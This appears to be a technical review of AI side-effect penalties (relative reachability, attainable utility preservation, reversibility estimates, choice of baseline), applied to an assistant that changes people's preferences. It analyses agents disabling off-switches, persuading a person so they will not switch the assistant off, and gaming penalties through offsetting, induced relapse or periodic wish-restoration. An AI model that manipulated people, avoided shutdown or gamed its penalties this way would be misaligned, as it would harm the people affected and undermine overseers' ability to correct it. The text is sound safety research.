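Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say isn't tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. They suggest using a set of representative states instead. The choice of states would greatly affect how a change of preferences is scored. In the version of the four-state case where the agent can't restore the wish, if the evaluator keeps only OP and PP, the agent can reach both from PP, so the undiscounted penalty is 0 instead of 0.5. If the evaluator keeps only OO and PO, the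 penalty is 1.

For the future-task version, Krakovna and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could get from one state to another. They tested it on Soko-coin, a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and may jam boxes against walls to reach the coins sooner. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using the learned estimate caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 both for an agent with no penalty and for one rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state. In the much smaller Box environment, the agent averaged 0.22 side effects with the network and none with the exact method. These results are encouraging as a first step, but the environments were still gridworlds and contained no people whose preferences the agent could change.

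More recent theory gives a reason for caution about scaling up this way. Learning algorithms for large environments usually check a value function's defining equations on only a sample of states and rely on generalization for the rest. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a negative result for such algorithms and extends it to hindsight experience replay, a popular way to learn whether an agent can get from one state to another. An error of this kind could harm the person in the programme or accidentally protect them, as it would if the network wrongly estimated that there is no way back from PP.

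### Estimating reversibility from what happens

Another line of work estimates reversibility from the order of events. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) train a network to put randomly chosen moments from an agent's experience into chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, the actions between them are probably irreversible as a sequence. A broken vase always comes after an intact one, but an open door comes before a closed one about as often as after. The network can learn this without anyone labelling which actions are reversible.

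*Learning to Undo* estimates the reversibility of a step from one state to another with a score, the share of paired observations in which the second state came later. A share near 1 means the step is effectively irreversible, and a share near 0.5 means it's reversible.

This estimate treats the pleasure programme quite differently from relative reachability. If, in the training data, the assistant takes people from OO through PO to PP and leaves them there, PP always comes after OO. The estimate is then 1, so the step counts as irreversible even though the agent could undo it. If the assistant only moves people and they keep walking out, OO and PO alternate and the estimate is close to 0.5.

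*Learning to Undo* lists this dependence on the agent's own behaviour as a weakness. An agent that rarely goes back may label reversible steps as irreversible, which is a mistake for a robot that has never tried a door. In PP, that label is closer to the truth than the exact calculation, because a way back that nobody will take leaves the person trapped. But the estimate would also be 1 for teaching a child to read, since children who can read always come after children who can't. And if the assistant spent its training changing people's wishes back and forth, the estimate for PP would move towards 0.5.

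The method in *Learning to Undo* counts returns directly. Its penalty is λ(1 − Φ), where Φ is a running estimate of the probability that the agent returns within K steps to the state it acted in. When the assistant takes someone from OO to PP and leaves them there, Φ falls towards 0 for both steps, and the penalty for each rises towards λ. If the assistant only moves the person, they soon go home, so there is no penalty once Φ has settled. Relative reachability does not distinguish between these two cases.

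This penalty has two problems. First, it applies only to the steps that lead to PP. Each later step of waiting begins and ends in PP, which counts as an immediate return, so the rest of the person's stay adds no penalty. Second, the assistant can avoid most of the penalty. If K is 10, it can restore the old wish once every ten steps and then change it again before the person has time to leave. Every step from PO to PP then has a return on record, although the person never leaves the programme.

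In the experiments, a rollback operation made more difference than this estimate. It returned the agent to its previous state after a step that looked bad enough. In CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the full method reduced falls by more than 99.8%, and tests with parts of the method removed showed that rollback was the critical component. Rollback is possible in a simulator, but there is no such operation for a person.

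*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned classifier of irreversible states only to decide when a robot should call for human help. This is sensible when the robot is stuck on its back. In PP, a classifier trained on what the agent could undo would flag nothing, and if the assistant called for help anyway, the person would tell it that everything was fine.

### Reversibility for agents that use software tools

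The newest work applies similar ideas to language-model agents that edit files, send messages and change databases. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides their actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it can do nothing about. Undoing an action with an exact inverse only requires running the inverse, which typically takes little work. According to the paper, the effects of the last two kinds can be made easier to deal with only by changing the tools, for example by adding operations that compensate for earlier ones. *POLAR* searches backwards from what an agent has done for calls that would reverse it. Under either scheme, giving the assistant a tool that reliably restores old wishes would make changing them look less serious, just as it does with relative reachability.

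Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent for their own five classes of reversibility. One condition of their test for exact restoration is that the acting party needs no one else's help. This is a sound rule for a database, since a backup is of little use if the only person who can unlock it is unavailable, but it has the wrong effect when applied to a person's wishes. An assistant that needs the person's cooperation to restore their old wish fails the test, while one that can restore it whether or not they agree meets this condition.

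Waghmare and Sufi's treatment of messages is better suited to people. If an agent deliberately sends content to outsiders, they put the action in the least reversible class, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, because the readers may remember it. They don't count any ability the agent has to change the readers' minds back. A designer could apply the same rule to the person in the programme and treat every change in that person's wishes as permanent, however skilled the agent is. In the four-state case, this removes the steps from PP to PO and from OP to OO from the reachability calculation, and the undiscounted penalty for PP returns to 0.5. The designer would still need to know which actions change a wish, and would have to accept the same penalty for helping someone recover from an addiction as for creating one.

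## Scoring the same change with attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability measures which states an agent can still reach, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well the agent could do at a different goal. AUP penalizes any change in that ability, including an improvement. Penalizing improvements matters when an agent changes what people want, because an agent can usually do more once nobody objects.

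*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will get the reward function wrong at first. They write one, the agent optimizes it, and they correct the mistakes they see. The correction doesn't help if the agent has already destroyed equipment it needs to pursue the corrected goal. So the agent should stay able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody can specify it yet. The paper proposes that the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which designers can even choose at random. This works if the agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

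### The penalty and how the agent learns it

The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent would collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. With ∅ as the no-op, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Doubling a reward function doubles its Q-values without changing which policy is best. The designer therefore divides by a scaling term:

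SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This version requires positive auxiliary rewards. The designer can also divide by the penalty for some mild action. The agent then optimizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward, and λ scales the penalty, as β does in relative reachability. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that R is wrong.

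The agent learns all of this by Q-learning. After an action a takes it from s to s′, it computes a target for each auxiliary reward,

Q′ = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

and moves its old estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards Q′. It then makes the same update for its actual objective, with R_AUP as the reward. One run of experience therefore teaches the agent its task and also how well it could do at the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

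The target contains a maximum over actions, so attainable utility, like reachability, assumes the agent's best policy.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each built around one side effect. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the experimenters subtracted 2 points, without showing the agent, if it caused the side effect. In each trial they generated 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then followed its own estimates most of the time for another 2,000.

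The table compares full AUP with four other agents. Full AUP looks nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the environment. Model-free AUP has only its learned Q-values, and decrease-only AUP ignores gains in attainable utility.

| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | AUP | Model-free AUP | Decrease-only AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
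| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The learning curves for model-free AUP average 50 trials. Thirty auxiliary functions were more than the agent needed; five were enough. If the abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, the designer would presumably have to draw a huge number of random functions before one protected the crate. That five were enough is evidence that these abilities are related, at least in worlds of this size.

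In Correction, the episode ends unless the agent disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Ideally, the agent leaves the switch alone and never reaches its goal. Model-free AUP fails because it compares disabling the switch with waiting for only a single step. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect that reward forever. If it waits, it can still disable the switch on the next step, and the Q-value for waiting is calculated as if it will. The two values therefore differ by only 1. The difference between disabling the switch and actually being shut down would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's discount of 0.996.

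Full AUP corrects this with rollouts. It runs two simulations, one where the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and one where it does nothing throughout, and compares the auxiliary values at the end. In Correction, the agent is still running at the end of one simulation and shut down at the end of the other, so the penalty is large.

### Why gains count as well as losses

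Turner and colleagues penalize an agent even for becoming better able to do what its designers might want, because the designers must also be able to make the correction. Suppose the agent predicts that they will shut it down if it does nothing. Once it is off, it can't achieve any goal, so hiding from the designers raises all its auxiliary values. A penalty that covered only losses would be zero for hiding, but using the absolute difference makes avoiding shutdown one of the most heavily penalized things the agent can do. It also penalizes the agent for shutting itself down when nobody was going to.

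Krakovna and colleagues tested this separately in the same off-switch environment, using as their baseline the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. Agents penalized only for decreases in relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference in either measure left it alone. The outcome here therefore depends on whether the measure counts gains, and relative reachability could count them too. Turner and colleagues expect that an agent using relative reachability would pass all five gridworlds if its penalty used the absolute difference and compared each action with a no-op at that step.

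The two papers' results differ for one variant, which uses the starting state as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch, which they attributed to the action being irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent with this baseline left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues had tried much larger weights, which may explain the difference. They also warn that their result about gains depends on how shutdown works. It does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

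Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can discourage the agent from making desirable changes. An assistant that repairs a broken lift gains access to more of the building, and AUP penalizes that gain much as it would penalize the loss from breaking a working lift.

### The four-state case

To compare AUP with relative reachability, we give the agent one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 for every step that begins in that state, and set γ to 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume for now that the person stays put when the agent waits, so an agent pursuing any state can remain in it. The columns show the Q-values of the three actions available in OO.

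| Auxiliary reward for being in | Wait | Move the person | Change the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| PO | 8.1 | 9 | 7.29 |
| PP | 7.29 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| OP | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Total | 33.49 | 33.49 | 33.49 |

Moving the person changes the four values by 0.9, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.81, which add up to 3.42. Dividing by 33.49 gives a scaled penalty of about 0.10. Changing the wish produces the same four differences in another order, so its penalty is also about 0.10. In both cases the gains exactly cancel the losses, so AUP registers a change only because it takes absolute values before adding them up. A version that counted only decreases would give each action half the penalty.

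As with relative reachability, the penalty for changing the wish is much larger if the agent can't restore it. The differences then add up to 18.81 and the scaled penalty is about 0.56, while the penalty for moving the person is still 0.10.

The penalty is small when the agent can restore the wish, and a different choice of auxiliary goals would not help much. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a bound that explains this. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other, with certainty, in at most k steps. Then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the most it can attain from one state differs from the most it can attain from the other by no more than

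(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, this bound is 1 for neighbouring states and 1.9 for OO and PP, although values can go as high as 10. The paper treats the bound as an advantage, because an agent that can put a crate back should be free to move it. But the bound also gives AUP the same weakness as relative reachability, which is that agents that are good at changing wishes back get a low penalty.

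If the person can walk, as in the original case, the penalty for either action from OO is still about 0.10 (2.61 out of 25.82). From PO, waiting would let the person go home, so the penalty for changing the wish there is about 0.13. The assistant can avoid that penalty by going through OP, where the penalty is 0.10 for changing the wish and zero for waiting. Moving the person and then changing the wish would bring a total penalty of about 0.23, so under a one-step comparison the penalty is lower if the assistant changes the wish without moving the person.

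Rollouts remove this advantage. If the assistant moves the person and then waits, the person walks home and the simulation ends in OO, just as it would have if the assistant had done nothing, so the penalty is zero. If the assistant changes the wish and then waits, the simulation ends in PP. The auxiliary values for OO and PP then each differ from their no-op values by 1.9, so the penalty is 3.8 out of a total of 27.57, or about 0.14. AUP now penalizes only changing the wish, because the simulation includes what the person does when left alone. The penalty is still small because the assistant could change the wish back.

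### A person with an off-switch

So far the person's wish has affected where they go, but not what happens to the assistant. Now suppose that a person who wants their old life at the start of a step also switches the assistant off in that step with probability 0.5, while a person who wants the programme never does. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the assistant is on, and γ is still 0.9.

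If the person already wants the programme, the assistant stays on for good, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the person wants their old life, the assistant has two relevant options:

- Persuading them is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. The assistant may still be switched off during this step, but after that it is safe.
- Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.475. If the assistant survives the step, its best policy is to persuade them on the next one.

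The difference is 2.025, and dividing it by 3.475 gives a scaled penalty of about 0.58. Moving the person incurs no penalty under this auxiliary reward, because it doesn't affect whether they use the switch. So AUP can penalize a change of preferences heavily even when the agent could reverse it, provided the change adds to the agent's power. The bound for reversible changes doesn't apply here, because an assistant that has been switched off can't persuade anyone.

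A penalty that counts only decreases in attainable utility would be zero for the persuasion, because the assistant's attainable utility goes up. As a protection against manipulation, this penalty would exempt the manipulation that most helps the agent.

Even 0.58 understates the assistant's gain, for the same reason that model-free AUP fails Correction. The value of waiting is calculated as if the assistant will persuade the person one step later. If it never persuaded them, staying on would be worth only about 1.82. A nine-step rollout compares an assistant that has persuaded the person and has an even chance of still being on with one that has almost certainly been switched off, which raises the unscaled difference from 2.025 to about 4.99.

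Whether the penalty prevents the persuasion depends on λ. Suppose the assistant's own task also gives it a reward of 1 for each step it is on. Persuading the person is then worth 5.5 − 0.58λ and never persuading them is worth 1.82, so with the one-step penalty λ has to exceed about 6.3. It has to be this large because the agent is penalized only once for changing the person's mind, and that penalty has to outweigh everything the agent gains from the change afterwards. The default in the gridworlds was 0.67, but there the agent could collect its task reward only once.

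### What a measure of the agent's power leaves out

In an interview on AXRP, Turner said he didn't think AUP did much to prevent manipulation, except where the agent would manipulate people to gain power. The off-switch example supports his view, because the penalty of 0.58 measures how much longer the assistant can expect to run and doesn't depend on what the person loses by entering the programme. The assistant would receive the same penalty for helping the person want to recover in the clinic version of the case, or for honestly answering a nervous owner's questions if the owner then stopped reaching for the switch.

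The penalty also depends on how readily the person objects.

| Chance per step of switching the assistant off | Value of persuading | Value of waiting | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.91 | 9.83 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 8.37 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.475 | 0.58 |

This auxiliary reward doesn't protect someone who hates the programme but would never dare to switch anything off. Nor does it penalise any other change that leaves the assistant's prospects the same. The assistant could persuade a person to give up their friends or their religion, and the penalty would be zero as long as the person remained just as likely to use the switch. Adding the four auxiliary rewards for states would restore the small penalty for changing the wish, but only for wishes that the evaluator had recorded in the state.

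If an assistant has wrongly persuaded someone, AUP penalises it again for restoring their readiness to object. Suppose the person is in PP and wants to stay, and the assistant reminds them of what they liked about their old life until they want it back. They don't use the switch during that step, because they still wanted the programme when it began, but they may from the next step on. The assistant's attainable utility is 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, compared with 10 if it had kept quiet, so the scaled penalty is about 0.41. The unscaled loss, 4.05, is twice the 2.025 the assistant gained by persuading them. The scaled penalty is less than twice as large only because the loss is divided by 10, the attainable utility of an assistant that nobody will switch off.

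This follows from the designers' aim that an agent should neither avoid being shut down nor shut itself down. Making somebody more likely to switch it off is a partial form of shutting itself down. In the gridworlds, the agent can't change whether anyone wants it off, so meeting that aim is enough. When the agent can change what a person wants, the rule preserves that person's current readiness to object, which is helpful before the agent has persuaded them and harmful afterwards.

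Turner explained on AXRP that AUP uses the robot's abilities, even though the side effects that matter are losses to people, because the robot's possible actions are known and a human's are hard to specify. He also argued that if the human can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much the human can lose. Both conditions seem to hold in PP, but the person won't ask for the correction, so the limit has no practical effect. Turner agreed with the interviewer that AUP's usefulness depends on people having some control over the agent, since otherwise the agent would pursue an imperfect goal indefinitely. He thought some versions would do a lot to keep an agent willing to be switched off, but he wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible, meaning open to correction in general.

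### From gridworlds to SafeLife

AUP's early experiments used environments with a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The paper said relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change on their own.

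Turner and colleagues took up the problem the following year. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns of cells. The experimenters scored side effects by how much it disturbed unrelated green patterns, compared with how those patterns would have developed naturally. There were billions of possible states, so the agent couldn't learn Q-values for random reward functions. Instead, it acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize this reward and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task under the AUP penalty.

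The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. In the hardest of the four tasks, where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of its side effects. In the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% of PPO's side effects. It did less well in the other two tasks. It removed only about a quarter of the side effects in the pruning task, and in a building task with more green cells it caused 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward. A crude penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value protected the green cells better than AUP in both of these tasks. In the hardest task, though, the agent trained with that penalty usually wandered about without earning any reward.

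More auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also point out that an agent may affect distant things without changing its own auxiliary values. SafeLife's green cells have no preferences, so the tests provide little direct evidence about preference change, but an agent could easily change what somebody wants without changing its own auxiliary values.

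Turner later became less optimistic about using impact penalties to contain very capable systems. One reason he gave on the AXRP podcast was that competing firms would keep lowering the penalty to get more out of their agents. In the introduction to his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), he writes that the dissertation doesn't offer a reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

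*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) uses the same form of penalty but replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from arbitrary evaluators, such as smaller language models. It penalizes an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. An agent that could first persuade the evaluators to score the action and the default alike would avoid the penalty, whatever the action's effects.

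## Choosing the baseline when preferences also change on their own

So far, the preferences of the person in the four-state case have changed only because of the agent. Real people's preferences also change on their own. Natural drift is the change that would have happened without the agent, and a penalty has to separate it from the change the agent caused. The deviation measure can't do this because it only measures how far apart two states are, so the separation depends on the choice of baseline.

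Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines for the state at time t:

- The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state that would exist at time t if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would exist at time t if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

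The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects if the designer compares only the next state. When the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it is on the belt in the baseline too. The usual remedy is to compare inaction rollouts, the do-nothing simulations that full AUP runs, from the actual state and from the baseline. Turner and colleagues make the comparison at a single later step, whereas Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps. For relative reachability, they replace the reachability of each state x with

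RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ R(s₍ₖ₎; x)

where s₍ₖ₎ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s. The weights add up to 1, and nearer steps get more weight.

### Sushi and Vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in two gridworlds with conveyor belts. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps, so it has time left afterwards.

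| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | RR and AUP agents take the customer's food; unreachability agents leave it | All agents rescue the vase and leave it safe |
| Inaction | All agents leave the food | Discounted unreachability and RR agents put the vase back to break, as do all agents penalized for gains as well as losses; undiscounted agents penalized only for losses leave it safe |
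| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | All agents leave the food | All agents leave the vase safe |

(A discounted AUP agent penalized only for losses gave mixed results with the inaction baseline, probably because its learning had not converged.)

Taking the customer's food is interference, or preventing a change the agent did not cause when the task doesn't require it. With the starting-state baseline, a meal counts as an irreversible loss whoever eats it. Putting the vase back is offsetting, or undoing one's own progress on the task to reduce the penalty. In the inaction baseline the vase has broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. The agent collects its reward of 50 and then puts the vase back to remove the deviation. Undiscounted measures that count only losses avoid this because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so there is no penalty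 to remove.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with attainable utility preservation (AUP). The version that used the starting state as its baseline stopped a pallet on its way to a person, and the version that used inaction put a vase it had rescued back on the conveyor belt.

Unreachability passes Sushi because the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, as in the Box environment, so the result is not very reassuring. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the penalty as equivalent to a movement penalty. The same would happen with a detailed model of a person, since people remember things and get older, and so never return to exactly the same state.

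### Stopping people from changing their minds

Suppose a friend's letter is due to arrive in the first step of the four-state case. It will make the person want the programme unless the assistant hides the letter. The assistant can't restore the old wish, and the penalty averages over the same four states as before.

With the starting-state baseline, the undiscounted RR penalty is 0.5 at every step after the person reads the letter, the same as when the assistant itself changed the wish. If the assistant hides the letter, the penalty is 0. An assistant with no task would therefore hide the letter and anything else that might change the person's mind, shielding a contented person's current wish from their friends' influence.

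An assistant that could restore the old wish would have no such reason under the undiscounted penalty, because it would not lose access to anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for the new wish would be 0.0475 per step. The assistant could avoid it by hiding the letter or by changing the person's mind back afterwards.

The inaction baseline removes the incentive to hide the letter. The person reads the letter in the baseline too, so letting it arrive brings no penalty. Hiding it causes a deviation from this baseline, and the assistant that can't restore the wish receives a discounted penalty of 0.0475 per step for hiding it.

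### Undoing a change the person asked for

Offsetting is easiest to see in the clinic version, where O is a life of addiction and P is a clinic. This time the person asks the assistant for help, and the assistant earns a single reward when the person is in the clinic and wants recovery. Without the assistant, the person would have stayed addicted, so the inaction baseline is still OO.

After the assistant gets its reward, PP adds a discounted penalty of 0.0475β at each step while the person stays well. If the assistant changes the wish back and waits, the person leaves the clinic and the penalty falls to 0. The assistant therefore has a reason to cause a relapse at any positive β, just as the agent in Vase has a reason to break the vase it rescued.

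In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting isn't always bad. Their example is an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house, so the agent should offset this by closing the door. Opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas in the belt example, saving the vase was the task itself. They suggest using the task reward to distinguish the two cases, by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. An assistant that gets a reward of 1 for each step the person is in the clinic and wants recovery will keep them there as long as β is below about 21.

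This relies more on the reward, which is reasonable because a designer should at least know what the task is. It doesn't help if the designer describes the task badly. Rewarding the assistant for each step in the pleasure programme protects the wish to stay there as strongly as rewarding it for each step in the clinic protects recovery.

### Accepting the altered preference

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. An assistant with this baseline lets the letter arrive because a no-op would let it arrive too, and it has no reason to cause a relapse because waiting in PP changes nothing. As with AUP, rollouts help it distinguish moving a person from changing what they want. With both discount factors at 0.9, the RR penalty from OO is 0.00475 for moving the person but 0.0475 for changing the wish.

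But the penalty applies only to the step in which the assistant acts. Once the person is in PP, they would stay there after a no-op, so each further step adds no penalty. Over 100 steps, an assistant that changes the wish and lets the person walk in collects 99 in task reward. The inaction baseline prevents this if β is above about 21. With the stepwise baseline, the total penalty is 0.0475β, so β would have to exceed about 2,100.

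RR also penalizes the assistant in PP for restoring the old wish. The penalty is 0.0475, with or without rollouts, the same as for changing the wish in the first place.

*Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, which condenses a 2020 post by Krakovna, describes this as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. Krakovna gives the example of a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination, but will hit a pedestrian crossing at a red light further along the road unless it brakes. Rollouts penalize accelerating for the predicted collision, but the penalty is the same whether or not the car brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty and braking probably does. Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan the agent judges best at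 the start may no longer look best once it is under way.

An assistant might face the same situation with a nervous patient who needs a scan. The assistant makes the patient want to be in hospital, and the scan goes well. The stepwise penalty has already applied to this change, and would apply again if the assistant restored the patient's old wish to be at home. Under the inaction baseline, the patient would still want to be at home, so the assistant still has a reason to restore that wish.

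Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that it already does, and the inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will make it do so. The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep adjusting things in response to what the agent does. This holds when a robot leaves a chair in the wrong place, because somebody will move the chair. But in PP, the assistant has removed the wish that would have prompted the person to adjust anything.

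As a compromise for tasks with infrequent rewards, Krakovna proposes restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward. This would work well in the clinic, because the baseline would restart once the person wanted recovery, and the assistant would have no reason to cause a relapse. In the pleasure programme, the assistant earns a reward at every step, so the baseline would restart in PP and the penalty would disappear.

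### Influence that lapses unless the agent renews it

Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues, returns to his natural preferences after one step without the system's influence. The system can also influence him again in one step, so both of his preference states are always reachable. The undiscounted RR penalty is therefore 0 at every step, even if the system influences Bob every day and he never returns to his natural preferences.

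Discounting at 0.9 helps a little. From the influenced state, Bob's natural state is one step away, so the loss of reachability is 0.1, or 0.05 when averaged over the two states. If Bob starts in his natural state, all three baselines give this figure under a simple one-step comparison, because he would still be in that state under each of them. To deter the influence, β has to exceed 20 times the system's gain from it per step. If influencing Bob gains the system 100 more per step than waiting, β has to be above 2,000.

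For the rewards that Carroll and colleagues give, the exact threshold for β depends on whether the system compares long-run rewards or only those of the next step. If Bob judges each step by the preferences he has when it begins, influencing him yields 100 a step once he has changed, while always leaving him alone yields 10. The long-run gain from influencing him is 90 a step, so β must exceed about 1,800 to prevent it. The influenced Bob gives −100 to being left alone, 200 less than he gives to being influenced again, so a system that looks only one step ahead would continue influencing him unless β exceeded 4,000.

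These weights depend on the units of reward, so dividing all of Bob's rewards by 100 would also divide the weights by 100. The comparison with permanent influence doesn't depend on units. If the system could trap Bob in the influenced state permanently, the penalty with the inaction baseline would be 0.5 per step, and a β of 180 would outweigh the same long-run gain of 90. A designer who set β by testing permanent changes could easily end up with a tenth of the weight needed to stop influence that the system keeps renewing.

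Inaction rollouts make the penalty even smaller. In the simulation, Bob recovers as soon as the system stops acting, so the two rollouts differ only at their first state. Averaging over later steps with a discount of 0.9 reduces the penalty from 0.05 to 0.005 and raises the long-run threshold for β from 1,800 to 18,000. Comparing the rollouts at a single later step, as Turner and colleagues do, gives a penalty of 0, so no weight is high enough. Rollouts test how Bob would fare without the system, which is of little use to a designer whose system is present every day.

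If the system could instead influence Bob in a way that lasts until it reverses the change, the stepwise penalty would be 0.05 once, rather than 0.05 at every step for influence it has to renew. Under a one-step comparison, the stepwise baseline therefore favours the more lasting influence.

### Filtering out what would have happened anyway

Without a baseline, the future-tasks method's reward for being able to do a random later task creates its own incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with two states. By default, the world moves irreversibly from x₀ to x₁, but the agent can keep it in x₀. If F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task will be to reach x₀ or x₁, the agent prevents the move whenever

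F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1)

Suppose x₀ is a person's present wish and x₁ is the one they are about to adopt permanently. With γ at 0.9, the agent will let them change their mind only if a task involving the new wish is at least ten times as likely as one involving the old. The paper uses a uniform distribution over tasks, so the agent would always intervene.

The solution is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which the method runs from the start of the episode to place the imaginary reference agent that also has to reach the goal. In a deterministic world, if the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the value of the task is

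γ^max(N, N′)

The larger of the two numbers can't be less than N′, so no policy can earn more than γ^N′. The baseline policy earns exactly that, so an agent with no other task can't do better than to follow it. In the two-state example, the reference agent can't return from x₁ to x₀, so a task to reach x₀ is worth nothing to either agent. The agent no longer has a reason to keep the person's old wish available, and it loses some value by delaying the new one.

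Using a baseline policy reduced interference in Sushi. In the exact version of the method, the average fell from one interference per episode to zero. When a neural network estimated the values, it fell from 0.64 to 0.05.

The proof covers only deterministic worlds, and natural drift is rarely so predictable. Krakovna and colleagues describe a human who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the human alone in those cases and still avoid breaking the vase in the others. This requires comparing each outcome with the default under the same chance events, which Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do outside a simulation.

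The error can be large for preferences. Suppose one person in ten would come to want the programme without any help, and the assistant can't change that wish back. If the designer compares one of these people with the average default, the undiscounted RR penalty is 0.45 a step, even though the assistant did nothing. The assistant can avoid the penalty by stopping that person from changing their mind. If the designer used the correct default for that person, the penalty for leaving them alone would be 0. The designer could estimate the one-in-ten figure from data on natural drift, but wouldn't learn which people it applied to.

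Even with a perfect forecast, the filter would penalise some manipulation too little, because it compares outcomes regardless of how they came about. If someone would have entered the programme at step 50 anyway, an assistant that changes their wish at step 1 incurs a penalty only until step 50. An assistant that knew whose preferences were likely to change on their own could therefore manipulate those people at a lower penalty.

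### Doing nothing when people rely on the system

The two inaction baselines and the baseline policy, the three remedies for interference and delayed effects, all depend on a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no harm compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. They suggest following the road as a better default, but it is hard to define such a default without reference to the task.

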